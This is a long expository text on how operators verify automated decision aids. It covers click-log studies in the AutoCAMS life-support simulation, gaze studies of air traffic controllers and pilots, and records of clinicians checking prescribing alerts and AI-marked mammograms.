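The gauges in the task battery are always in view, so researchers have to infer from gaze which reading a person used. AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, hides each reading until the user clicks on it. Dietrich Manzey's laboratory in Berlin used it to record which readings people opened before they accepted an aid's diagnosis. Some people who followed a wrong diagnosis had skipped some of the readings they needed to detect the error, but others had opened all of them.

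### From the alarm to the repair order

The simulated system automatically controls the cabin's oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Occasionally a valve leaks, a sensor gives false values, or another part fails. A red alarm then comes on, and the aid displays a diagnosis. The operator has to send a repair order that matches the fault.

The operator can accept the diagnosis at once or check it against the raw data (tank levels, valve flow rates and a graph of each subsystem's recent history). Each reading appears when the operator clicks on it and disappears after 10 seconds. Two to four readings are enough to check most diagnoses. If the operator sends the right repair order, the alarm turns green after 60 seconds and the system runs automatically again. If the order is wrong, the alarm stays red, and the operator has to control the faulty subsystem by hand until a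 correct repair is complete.

As side tasks, the operator must record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon as fast as possible each time it appears, which is once or twice a minute. Checking a diagnosis can therefore delay other work, as it would in a control room.

The participants, usually engineering students, spend about four hours learning to diagnose faults without help before they use the aid. The researchers tell them that the aid is highly but not perfectly reliable and warn them to check its diagnoses. The aid then gives a run of correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. On this critical trial, the raw data clearly contradict the aid's diagnosis.

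### What counts as a complete check

For each fault, the Berlin researchers worked out which readings, or parameters, an operator would need to confirm the diagnosis. This list set the standard for checking in advance, as Moray's eutactic rate of looking did.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a measure called automation verification information sampling, or AVIS:

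$$\text{AVIS} = \frac{\text{needed parameters that the operator opened}}{\text{all parameters needed to check the diagnosis}}$$

AVIS counts only the parameters opened between the alarm and the first repair order. If checking a diagnosis requires four parameters and the operator opens three of them, AVIS is 75%. Opening an unrelated temperature graph does not raise the score.

Manzey and colleagues used two versions of the score, which differ in which parameters count as needed. The first counts all relevant parameters, meaning those that could help to check the diagnosis. The second counts only the necessary parameters, the smaller set that the operator must check to be sure. If the fault in the example has six relevant parameters, including the four necessary ones, the same three clicks give 50% on the first version and 75% on the second.

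The simplest faults had two necessary parameters, and harder ones had three or four. The hardest required two parameters and two control actions, because the operator had to intervene in the system to tell two possible faults apart. For these faults, AVIS also counted the control actions.

AVIS gives every item on the list equal weight, although some may be more informative. An operator who scores 75% may have opened three readings that fit both the aid's diagnosis and the true fault, and skipped the only one that distinguishes them. So when someone follows a wrong diagnosis, knowing whether they checked every item is more useful than knowing their percentage.

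The second measure, automation verification time (AVT), is the time in seconds from the alarm to the operator's acceptance or rejection of the diagnosis. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey on one of the same experiments, measured AVT up to the point when the operator confirmed or vetoed the aid's diagnosis. The 2012 paper measured it up to the first repair order, right or wrong, so its AVT also includes the time an operator spends finding the right diagnosis after rejecting the aid's. Both versions include any time spent on the side tasks.

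### Failures met in training

The laboratory first used this approach to test whether people check an aid more after seeing it fail. In an experiment with 24 people, some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others only heard that this could happen. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but not always completely. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of the participants followed the wrong diagnosis on the critical trial, and that these people had generally checked poorly.

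Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, repeated the design with a different kind of failure, the missed alarm. During training, the aid failed to report two of ten faults for half the students and reported all ten for the other half. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth, so the same session tested for both omission and commission errors. The results cover 23 students.

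Bahner and colleagues measured how much students relied on the alarm's silence by counting their clicks on the raw data in the two minutes before each fault, when nothing seemed wrong. Students who had experienced missed alarms in training made about 19 clicks a minute, and the others made about 14. At the first missed alarm, 18% of the students with that experience failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 80% of those without it. At the second, the figures were 18% and 22%, probably because the students without that experience had learned from the first missed alarm what the others had learned in training.

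Training therefore changed both the clicking and the errors, but the averages for the two groups are weak evidence that the extra clicks prevented errors. Students who noticed the first missed alarm had not checked significantly more than those who overlooked it. With only 23 students, the study could easily have missed a real difference, so this result doesn't rule out that the extra clicks helped.

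Experience with missed alarms did not make students more careful about diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant parameters. Although the aid had already missed two faults in the same session, 74% of the students followed its wrong diagnosis, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe the reverse pattern in earlier data from the laboratory, where people who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not click more while the alarm was silent.

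Researchers found something similar when they trained 45 people on another simulated control task and tested them a week later. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. People seem to learn which function of an aid fails, not that the whole aid is unreliable. This is reasonable if the functions fail independently, but it means training has to include a failure of each one.

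### Complete checks that failed

The first experiment in the 2012 paper had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group had no aid. The second had an aid that gave only a diagnosis, and the third had one that also listed the steps to take. The fourth group's aid carried out those steps once the student confirmed the diagnosis. Students with an aid used it for three 40-minute blocks. It diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed the nineteenth.

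While the aid was working correctly, students opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary parameters, and this hardly changed between blocks. Their sampling of relevant parameters fell, however, which Manzey and colleagues interpret as an improvement in efficiency. The students had mostly learned which readings they could do without, but a researcher who recorded only the sampling of relevant parameters might have reported growing complacency.

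Students checked somewhat less thoroughly when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. Students with the most automated aid were the most likely to leave the hardest checks incomplete, usually by opening the readings but skipping the control actions. They also accepted diagnoses faster, in 20.9 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two aided groups.

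An earlier AutoCAMS experiment found the opposite. People spent longer on checks when they had the most automated aid, which gave them a fixed interval to veto its plan. They couldn't speed up the repair by confirming early, so they may have had less reason to rush.

Students opened more than 90% of the necessary readings, but 18 of the 42 with an aid still followed its wrong diagnosis. The fault wasn't too difficult for them, because 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed it correctly. The errors also weren't concentrated among students with the most automated aid, five of whom followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with six and seven in the other two aid groups.

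Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had not opened all the parameters they needed to see that it was wrong. The other 11 had opened all of them. AVIS on this trial did not differ significantly between the students who followed the diagnosis and those who rejected it.

A rough calculation also suggests that skipped readings can't explain most of the errors. Students opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings, so they skipped about one in 15. If a single reading would have exposed the wrong diagnosis and students skipped readings at random, about one student in 15 would have missed the error because they hadn't opened that reading. The share of students who actually missed it was more than six times as high.

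The two groups did differ in how long they spent on each parameter, but only on the critical trial. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent much longer on each parameter than they had before, while those who followed it kept to their usual pace. During the earlier blocks, when the aid was right, the two groups had spent about the same time, so this measure could not have predicted who would make the error. Students probably slowed down because they had noticed that something didn't fit. They may also have spent some of the extra time finding the true fault, since timing continued until they sent a repair order.

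The students who followed the aid kept the same pace, whereas someone who noticed a contradictory reading and then decided to trust the aid would probably have hesitated. Manzey and colleagues suggest that many of these students still opened readings out of routine but had stopped paying attention to them, though they did not consider the click log conclusive evidence of this. Duley and colleagues had already found signs of such looking without seeing in their study with overlaid gauges.

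### Asking people what they had just seen

Their second experiment, with 88 engineering students, therefore used questions as well as the log. All the students used the aid that carried out repairs itself. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the critical wrong diagnosis. The student then had to say what the aid had diagnosed, which parameters they had opened, and how the most important readings related to one another.

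Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not completed the check. The other five had opened everything necessary, but only one could report the contradictory readings correctly, and that student could give no clear reason for following the aid anyway.

Three of the remaining four said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, although the reading they had opened was much lower. They would have seen a standard flow if the aid had been right. The fourth could not recall how two readings were related, though the log showed that he had opened both.

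Manzey and colleagues concluded that there are three routes to a commission error:

| Route | Necessary readings | What the student could report | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete check | At least one unopened | Not needed to identify this route | 6 |
| Looking without seeing | All opened | Contradiction misreported or not recalled | 4 |
| Discounting | All opened | Contradiction reported correctly | 1 |

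The questions were not too hard in general, because only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall all the necessary parameters they had checked. But a student who notices a contradiction has a reason to think about it, which makes the values easier to remember. The three who reported a standard nitrogen flow may also have read the value correctly and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis they had accepted. Asking them immediately makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The number of students who looked at the necessary values without taking them in is therefore less certain than the number who didn't check everything necessary, which comes directly from the log.

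The distinction between the routes matters for prevention. Across the two experiments, 29 students followed a wrong diagnosis, and 13 of them had not completed every necessary step of the check. Software that blocked repairs until the operator had completed those steps could have prevented at most 13 of the errors, and fewer if some students had clicked without reading.

### What an early failure changed

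The second experiment also tested how people's experience of the aid affected their checking. Half the students met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. In each half, the critical failure came after either five or 20 correct diagnoses. These are the numbers who then followed the wrong diagnosis:

| Start of session | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
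| No early failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| Early failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The early failure significantly reduced commission errors. The number of correct diagnoses had no significant effect, and students without an early failure made fewer errors after the longer run. This is some evidence that a long run of correct answers does not steadily make people more careless, although the longest run lasted only two hours.

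Students who had experienced an early failure also opened more of the necessary parameters when the aid was right, 97.4% compared with 92.0% for students who had not. AVT did not differ significantly between the groups, so a researcher who had recorded only time would have missed this difference.

An early failure increased sampling in the long sessions and reduced errors overall, but the experiment doesn't show that students made fewer errors because they checked more. The sampling figures come only from the long sessions, in which students had 20 correct diagnoses, and the two groups there made almost the same number of errors, three and two. Most of the difference in errors came from the shorter sessions, where the count was six against none. An early failure may also have made students read more attentively, which AVIS cannot record.

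The increase in checking lasted longer than the loss of trust. Students in the longer sessions rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end. Their trust dropped sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but their sampling stayed high throughout. Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that a failure affects what people do for longer than it affects how much they say they trust the aid. Someone looking only at the trust ratings would have thought the effect of the failure was wearing off.

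The article *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* is less optimistic about this remedy, listing exposure to failures among interventions that have had little success. It also notes that people make commission errors both when they check too little and when they have opened enough information to avoid them. The AutoCAMS results partly support this caution. Missed alarms in training did not change commission errors, and the one clear reduction came after students had met a wrong diagnosis earlier in the same session. How long such an effect would last at work is unknown.

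### Checking more when tired

The Berlin laboratory also tested whether lack of sleep makes people check less. Thirty-two engineering students worked with the aid in two sessions a week apart, one during the day and one from 4 to 8 a.m., when they had been awake for more than 20 hours. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis late in the second session, which was the daytime session for half the students and the night session for the other half.

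The tired students checked more. They opened 97% of the necessary parameters at night and 92% by day, and AVT rose from 19.6 to 22.7 seconds. Only one of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis at night followed it, compared with seven of the 16 who received it by day. The researchers suggest that the students knew they were tired and took more care. This extra care came at the expense of slower responses to the icon and greater reported effort.

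Students checked more completely and made fewer errors at night, whereas in the experiment with early failures, more complete checking and fewer errors did not occur in the same condition. Without the click log, the low error rate at night would have been hard to explain. But tiredness may have changed how carefully students read as well as how many readings they opened, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of opening more readings.

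### Identifying in advance who will err

The missed-alarm experiment gives the best evidence that a record of checking could help a supervisor predict which operators are likely to miss a failure. Over the first nine faults, all of which the aid diagnosed correctly, students who later followed its wrong diagnosis opened 49% of the relevant parameters, compared with 89% for students who later rejected it.

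The students in the sleep experiment who received the wrong diagnosis during the day showed a similar pattern. Those who followed it had opened an average of 75.5% of the necessary parameters, compared with 94.9% for those who rejected it. The first group's checking had declined over the session, while the second group had remained careful. These averages include the critical trial, on which the groups opened 61.5% and 100% respectively, but that trial is too small a share of the data to explain the whole gap.

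The first experiment in the 2012 paper is much less encouraging. The two groups had similar AVIS scores even on the critical trial, and the time they spent on each parameter had not differed beforehand. A supervisor who flagged every incomplete check of the wrong diagnosis would have identified only seven of the 18 students who followed it. In the second experiment, the same rule would have identified six of 11. In both experiments, the flag would also have come too late to serve as a warning.

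The results may differ because the students' checking varied more in some experiments than in others. In the missed-alarm experiment, students checked an average of 60% of the relevant parameters, so some could have checked much more than others. Where the average was 93.5% of the necessary parameters, most students must have been close to the maximum. AVIS can then do little to distinguish them, and a larger share of the remaining errors probably comes from students who opened everything. About 80% of the students who erred in the missed-alarm experiment had incomplete checks, compared with 39% in the first experiment of the 2012 paper.

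A low score would also flag many people who don't go on to make an error. Manzey and colleagues note that almost all the students who had not experienced a failure skipped some of the checks, but only a minority followed the wrong diagnosis. This may be because it takes less information to refute a diagnosis than to confirm it. Someone who skips one reading can still see another that contradicts the aid.

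Both encouraging comparisons are also small, and each student received only one wrong diagnosis. The missed-alarm experiment compared 17 students who followed the wrong diagnosis with six who rejected it, and the daytime comparison was between groups of seven and nine students.

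## Where controllers and pilots look, and what they fail to see

Most participants in the task-battery and AutoCAMS experiments were students who had used the aid for a few hours. Gaze records suggest that air traffic controllers and airline pilots, who watch displays for a living, have the same two problems as the students. Some controllers looked less at the raw data when they had an aid, and some pilots looked at the indication that something was wrong and did nothing about it.

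### The same conflict with and without an aid

Controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart. A conflict is a pair of aircraft on course to come too close, and a controller can find one on the radar display by comparing positions, heights and speeds. An automated aid can make the same comparison and warn of conflicts in advance. The controller can then check the aid against the raw data on the radar display.

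Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested a conflict-detection aid with experienced controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which controllers and pilots would share decisions. While the aid was reliable, it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. In a second experiment, the aid failed on one conflict, and controllers were better at detecting that conflict when they worked without the aid.

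Controllers who missed the conflict had fixated on the radar less with the aid than when they handled the same conflict manually, while those who caught it showed no such difference. This is the clearest gaze evidence that an aid can reduce monitoring and that reduced monitoring is associated with misses. The Berlin alarm study compared different groups of students, but Metzger and Parasuraman compared controllers with themselves on the same conflict, so neither a general habit of looking around less nor the difficulty of the conflict can explain the result.

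As in the near-perfect automation study, however, some of the looks may have come after the person detected the conflict. If so, someone who noticed the conflict only when working manually would have fixated the radar more in that condition, even if they had watched equally carefully in both conditions before noticing it, while someone who noticed it both times would show no difference.

An aid that works properly may also take attention away from the raw data. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, tried to explain why aircraft over Sweden came too close together in 2011 and 2012 although the conflict-detection tool was working as designed. They suggest that controllers may have to divide their time between searching for conflicts themselves and examining the possible conflicts the tool presents. If so, the tool gives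 controllers more to look at and reduces how often they should ideally check everything else, so a drop in searching does not necessarily mean they trust the tool too much.

### Pilots who looked at the wrong mode

An airliner's autopilot has many modes, and the pilots have to know which are active. The flight mode annunciator, a strip on the main flight display, shows the active modes as abbreviations. On a Boeing 747-400, for example, the aircraft begins its descent at the planned point if the annunciator shows VNAV PTH, but stays level if it shows VNAV ALT.

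*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, describes a simulator experiment with 20 pilots that Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published in 2007. During the cruise, the researchers put the aircraft into VNAV ALT. Only four pilots made sure they had the right mode before the descent point. Of the other 16, nine had fixated the indication of the wrong mode and taken no action.

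More looking could therefore have helped at most seven of the 16. The proportion is similar in the AutoCAMS click logs, where 13 of 29 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had left their checks incomplete. But the pilots may have failed for a different reason. Some of the AutoCAMS students could not correctly report a reading they had just opened, whereas a pilot could correctly read "VNAV ALT" on the annunciator every few seconds and still make the error because they did not know what it would do. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

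Dill and Young's *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck* covers more than 230 simulator approaches by ten two-pilot airline crews at NASA's Langley Research Center. The pilot who was monitoring looked at the mode annunciator about every four seconds on average, and the pilot who was flying about every ten. In the five seconds before and after a mode change, however, they looked at it slightly less often than during the rest of the flight, so the changes evidently did not draw their eyes. A pilot who looks every four seconds will soon see the new mode, but has to remember the old one to notice that anything has changed.

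### Traffic in plain view

In some of these flights, the researchers sent another aircraft into the crew's path. The navigation display showed it correctly, but no alert sounded. In 13 of 27 or 28 such flights (Dill and Young give both totals), neither pilot commented on the intruder as it converged. Seven of those crews dealt with the problem only below 450 feet, after the aircraft in front had landed, and the other six never mentioned it.

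Dill and Young treated these flights as apparent cases of inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice something unexpected in plain view while busy with another task. At least one pilot was looking at the navigation display for about 27% of the 30 seconds after the conflict began, about the same share as during the rest of the flight. Looks lasted 3.5 to 4 seconds on average, which the researchers considered long enough to detect the intruder.

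This is weaker evidence of looking without seeing than the nine pilots provide. Twenty-seven per cent of 30 seconds is about eight seconds, or two average looks. The researchers also treated the whole navigation display as one area of interest, so a pilot could have spent both looks on the aircraft the crew had been told to follow. Crews who said nothing may still have seen the intruder, since Dill and Young acknowledge that some pilots may have taken it for a quirk of the simulation.

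The type of conflict seems to have strongly affected whether crews spoke up. They said nothing in six of the seven flights in which an aircraft on a parallel approach suddenly turned across their path, but in only one of the ten in which the intruder converged early. The crews may have had too little time to work out the sudden manoeuvre from the display. Dill and Young suggest that pilots have come to expect an alert when something goes wrong, and that designers may need to add one for each new hazard they display.

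### What a fixation leaves open

Mumaw and Billman give several reasons why looking at something is not the same as being aware of it. A pilot's eyes can rest on an instrument while the pilot thinks about a holiday or works out a complicated radio message. Someone checking a value can also miss that it is wrong because they expect it to be right. Mumaw and Billman give the example of Spanair flight 5022, which crashed after a visual check failed to reveal that the flaps were not set correctly for take-off.

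Pilots can also notice something, such as a rapidly changing airspeed, from the corner of the eye. They often then look straight at it, but the eye tracker records only that look, not the movement that prompted it.

Researchers have no agreed standard for a good overall pattern of looking. Dill and Young found no scan pattern common to their pilots, who spent 24% of each flight looking at the primary flight display, which shows the aircraft's attitude, speed and altitude. Two earlier studies reported 35% and 40%. The cockpits and procedures differed, so none of these figures can serve as a norm. The right rate of looking also changes from one phase of a flight to the next.

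Even the length of a look is ambiguous, because a short look could come from an expert or from someone checking without much attention. Mumaw and Billman mention evidence that short fixations may indicate expertise, because skilled pilots take in information faster. In AutoCAMS, however, the students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than those who accepted it.

Gaze is still useful evidence despite these objections. A pilot who never fixated the mode indication was probably unaware of the mode, since small text is hard to read from the corner of the eye. As with clicks, not looking is stronger evidence that a pilot missed the information than looking is that the pilot took it in. In the 747 experiment, gaze data identified seven pilots who might have benefited from looking and nine who needed something else.

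To find out what those nine needed, Mumaw and Billman recommend combining gaze with other measures. In the VNAV ALT case, a researcher could:

- hide the display for a moment and ask which mode is active, to learn whether the pilot took in the indication;
- ask what the aircraft will do at the descent point in that mode, to learn whether the pilot understands it;
- record whether the pilot changes the mode, to learn whether awareness led to action.

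Mumaw and Billman suggest that the correct control action may be the gold standard, because a pilot who takes it has probably completed all the earlier steps. A missing action is much less informative without the other records. Time can also help, because a pilot who dwells on a wrong mode for longer than usual may have sensed a problem without being able to resolve it.

Questions that interrupt a flight may lead pilots to monitor the display so they can answer. When the questions come afterwards, pilots may have forgotten something they noticed.

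### Four outcomes instead of two

Researchers at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University have tried to develop a measure that distinguishes looking from noticing. They treat detection as a continuum from not perceiving a warning to understanding its implications, although in practice they sort each warning into one of four categories. The warnings worked correctly in both of their experiments, so people missed warnings rather than errors by the aid. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about how people miss an aid's errors.

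Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, had 26 postgraduate students watch a 50-minute recording of simulated air traffic. The students had to count aircraft and record the type of each of 189 warnings, which stayed on the screen for ten seconds. In total, they failed to fixate 328 warnings, fixated another 109 without recording them, and recorded the wrong type for 95. In about 62% of these failures, the student never fixated the warning, a larger share than among the 747 pilots.

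Students looked at some warnings but missed them. The number and total duration of their fixations on these warnings did not differ reliably from those on warnings they recorded correctly. Students looked later at the warnings they missed, and their eyes made smaller jumps. The difference in jump size may arise simply because students had to move their eyes to the recording buttons when they recorded a warning.

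A statistical model used the gaze measures and the timing of the warnings to sort cases into the four categories, with 80% precision (the share of its labels that were right). One category was easy to identify, because the researchers had defined it as cases with no fixations and the model was given the number of fixations.

Li (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen Through Fixation Dynamics*, moved to a more realistic task. Twenty-seven people with air traffic control certificates and 11 experienced simulation hobbyists each managed 17 arriving aircraft for 40 minutes. Now and then the label of a passing aircraft turned red for five seconds, and the participant had to press a key. Li analysed 421 of these alerts:

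| | Pressed the key | Did not press the key |
|---|---|---|
| Fixated the alert | 291 | 21 |
| Did not fixate the alert | 57 | 52 |

Participants responded to 93% of the alerts they fixated and 52% of those they did not. Of the 73 alerts they missed, they had fixated 21, or 29%. Fixation and detection are clearly related, but the lack of a fixation is poor evidence that someone missed an alert. Some of the 57 responses without a recorded fixation could be measurement errors, since the eye tracker was accurate only to between half a degree and one degree. A label that turns red is also easy to notice from the corner of the eye. When an aid fails to report a conflict, there is no such signal, so detection without fixation is probably much rarer.

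### Predicting a miss from earlier gaze

Li trained models on these data for two purposes. One was to recognise which of the four outcomes had occurred, using eye movements from the seven seconds after the alert began. The best model was right 93% of the time, compared with about 84% for the best model that used conventional measures such as fixation counts and pupil size.

The 93% is probably too high. Missed alerts were rare, so Li balanced the four categories by adding synthetic cases, which an algorithm makes by blending real ones. The test set seems to have included some of these, and they may be easier to classify because they resemble the cases used in training. Li set aside a fifth of the data for testing, which would be only 84 of the 421 real alerts. The reported percentages instead fit a test set of 233 cases, which is a fifth of a data set with all four categories raised to 291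 cases each.

Recognizing a miss after the alert is also too late to prevent it. Li also tried to predict the outcome from eye movements before the alert, which avoids the problem that noticing an alert changes where people look. The model used a new set of measures, mainly how often a participant switched between short, medium and long fixations, and was right 78% of the time. But participants fixated and responded to 69% of the alerts, so always predicting that outcome would have been right 69% of the time without any gaze data.

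The share of failures that the prediction model identified in advance matters more for preventing misses. It identified 35% of the cases in which the participant neither looked nor responded, and 31% of those in which the participant looked but did not respond. Li then had a language model adjust how probable each outcome had to be before the prediction model forecast it. The best versions were about 80% accurate and identified between 53% and 64% of each kind of failure. Roughly two thirds of their failure predictions were correct.

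These results depend on how Li divided the eye-movement data. To get more examples, Li took ten five-second windows from the 14 seconds before each alert, each starting one second after the last, so neighbouring windows share four seconds of the same eye movements. If Li put windows from the same alert in both the training and test data, the model was partly tested on eye movements it had been trained on.

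The same type of model identified none of the failures when it was given only the last five seconds before each alert, and so one window per alert. There may have been too few examples to learn from, as Li suggests. The test contained only four alerts that participants had looked at and missed. But the result could also mean that much of the later improvement came from the overlap. Testing the model on new people would help settle this.

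## Clinicians checking prescribing alerts and AI-marked mammograms

Every warning in the Hong Kong experiments was correct. Clinicians who use an automated aid to prescribe medicines or read X-rays also have to deal with false warnings and missing ones. Records of what they check suggest that missing warnings are more dangerous, because people check much less where the aid has reported nothing.

### One entry to open

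Prescribing software can display an alert when a doctor enters a medicine that would harm the patient, for instance by interacting with another medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested such alerts with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each scenario gave a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe. One medicine was dangerous for that patient, and the student had to leave it out.

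In some scenarios the alerts worked. In others, the software gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false alert for a safe one. In the rest, the researchers switched the alerts off and told the students so. Students could always open the *Australian Medicines Handbook*, a standard reference, from the prescribing screen. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and instructed them to always double-check and to believe the handbook if it disagreed with an alert.

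Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, analysed the log of handbook use. They counted a check as sufficient if the student opened the handbook entry for the relevant medicine, which was either the dangerous one or the safe one with the false alert. A pharmacist had helped confirm that the entries contained enough information to expose the errors. Unlike AVIS, this measure is either yes or no. It is also lenient, since a student could open the entry and never reach the relevant line.

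The analysis covers six scenarios per student, two under each condition:

| Alerts | Opened the entry for the dangerous medicine | Prescribed it after opening the entry | Prescribed it without opening the entry | Prescribed it overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 113 of 240 (47%) | 40 of 113 (35%) | 73 of 127 (57%) | 47% |
| Correct | 106 of 240 (44%) | 8 of 106 (8%) | 12 of 134 (9%) | 8% |
| Wrong | 37 of 240 (15%) | 17 of 37 (46%) | 168 of 203 (83%) | 77% |

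Students with wrong alerts opened the crucial entry about a third as often as students with no alerts. But they still used the handbook. When the software gave a false alert, they opened the entry for that medicine in 111 of 227 scenarios (49%). The alerts seem to have led students to check the named medicines more and the others less. The Berlin students with the most reliable warning lights treated the gauges in much the same way.

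Students given a false alert still left out the safe medicine in 51 of 111 scenarios after opening the entry, compared with 96 of 116 when they had not opened it. Some who opened it may have read it correctly and decided that obeying the warning was safer.

### How much the unopened entries explain

In 185 scenarios, students prescribed a dangerous medicine that the software had failed to flag. In 168 of these (91%), they had not opened the medicine's entry, compared with less than half in AutoCAMS. This doesn't show that skipped checks caused 91% of the errors, because students with the alerts off also skipped more than half of these checks and did much better.

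Wrong alerts raised the error rate by 30 percentage points, from 47% to 77%. Suppose their only effect had been to make students open fewer entries, with the error rates for opened and unopened entries staying as they were with the alerts off. The overall error rate would then have been

$$0.154 \times 35.4\% + 0.846 \times 57.5\% \approx 54\%$$

which is a rise of only 7 points. If we use the error rates from the wrong-alert scenarios instead, the drop in opening accounts for about 12 points. So by this rough calculation, less opening explains between a quarter and two fifths of the increase. The rest comes from students who made more errors at the same recorded level of checking. When they didn't open the entry, they still avoided 43% of the dangerous medicines with the alerts off, presumably by using what they knew, but only 17% with wrong alerts. They may have stopped thinking about the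 medicines as well as stopped looking them up.

Lyell and colleagues consider it very likely that reduced checking caused errors. The experiment provides good evidence that the conditions affected checking, because every student worked under all three and the researchers varied which scenarios went with which condition. It is less certain that reduced checking caused the errors, because students chose which entries to open and may have looked up medicines they already suspected. That would make opening an entry look more useful than it is. However, a student who is sure that a medicine is dangerous has no need to open its entry, which would make opening look less useful than it is.

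Checking is only partly a fixed habit. Eleven students never opened the handbook and 34 used it in every scenario, but differences between students accounted for only 23% of the variation in the share of time they spent reading it. A supervisor could therefore infer only so much about a student's next check from the previous ones.

### Longer lists and mental effort

Half the scenarios listed three medicines, and the other half listed eight along with more symptoms and test results. The added information did not reliably change how often students opened the crucial entry or made errors. When the alerts were wrong, students prescribed the dangerous medicine in 79% of the short scenarios and 75% of the long ones.

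The share of time spent in the handbook fell from 33.6% in short scenarios to 19.5% in long ones, but the long scenarios took about twice as long (a median of 5 minutes 25 seconds, against 2 minutes 45 seconds). Multiplying each share by the median time gives roughly a minute of reading in both cases, spread over more medicines in the long scenarios.

The share of time students spent in the handbook was only slightly related to their errors. Students who prescribed the dangerous medicine had spent 24.7% of their time there, compared with 28.4% for those who avoided it. For false alerts, the figures were 23.6% for students who erred and 29.7% for those who did not. These averages exclude scenarios in which students opened nothing and include time spent on irrelevant entries, so they would be a poor way to identify a student about to err.

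In an analysis published in 2018, Lyell and colleagues found that students who missed dangerous medicines experienced lower cognitive load, or mental effort, than those who caught them, so overload does not seem to explain the misses. They found no such difference for false alerts. The researchers take the lower load as a sign that the students who missed errors put less thought into the task. But finding the dangerous medicine could itself have caused some of the extra effort among those who caught it.

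The students had no time limit and no other patients, and they knew less about medicines than experienced doctors do. Doctors on a busy ward might open fewer entries but also need fewer.

### What radiologists look at with AI marks

To check an AI's marks on a mammogram, a radiologist has to search the image itself for anything the AI missed, because no handbook can settle whether cancer is present. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*, a 2014 review, traces the first eye-position study in medical imaging to 1963, when Llewellyn-Thomas and Lansdown found that each person had their own search pattern and covered the image unevenly.

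*RadAI* (2026) describes later work on lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, which divided misses into three kinds. In a search error, the reader never fixates on the nodule. In a recognition error, the reader fixates on it but doesn't recognise it, and in a decision error, the reader recognises it but dismisses it. Search errors make up about a third of misses, so most misses would remain even if readers searched perfectly.

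Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, recorded the gaze of 12 breast-screening radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists read the mammograms with and without an AI system that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

| Average | Without AI | With AI | Statistically significant? |
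|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Sensitivity (cancers detected) | 81.7% | 87.2% | No |
| Specificity (healthy women cleared) | 89.0% | 91.1% | No |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | No |
| Share of the breast fixated | 11.1% | 9.5% | Yes |
| Fixation time on the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | Yes |
| Time to first fixation on the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | No |

The area under the curve measures how well the radiologists' level of suspicion separated women with cancer from women without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With AI, the radiologists were more accurate, looked at less of the breast and spent longer looking at the cancers.

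Any part of the breast within 2.5 degrees of visual angle of a fixation counts as fixated. Even without AI, radiologists fixated only about a ninth of the breast, yet they found more than four fifths of the cancers. They must therefore rule out much of the image using peripheral vision or at a glance.

### Is a narrower search harmful?

Gommers and colleagues call the narrower search more efficient. Their accuracy figures support this on average, and so does the AI's own performance. The AI alone did better than the radiologists using it, as the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe noted in an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, so if anything, these radiologists relied on the AI too little.

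Older research on unaided reading is mixed on whether looking more goes with better accuracy. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of lung cancer detection, found a strong association between covering more of the image and correctly finding nodules. The 2014 review reports that correct decisions tend to go with less viewing time. Both findings could be true, since careful readers may cover more of an image while easy cases take less time, but they don't show how much a radiologist should look.

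The best way to search a mammogram also depends on what the AI has already found. If the AI marks most cancers, a radiologist with limited time should spend more of it on the marked areas. Looking less at the rest of the breast could then be eutactic, in Moray's sense, rather than complacent.

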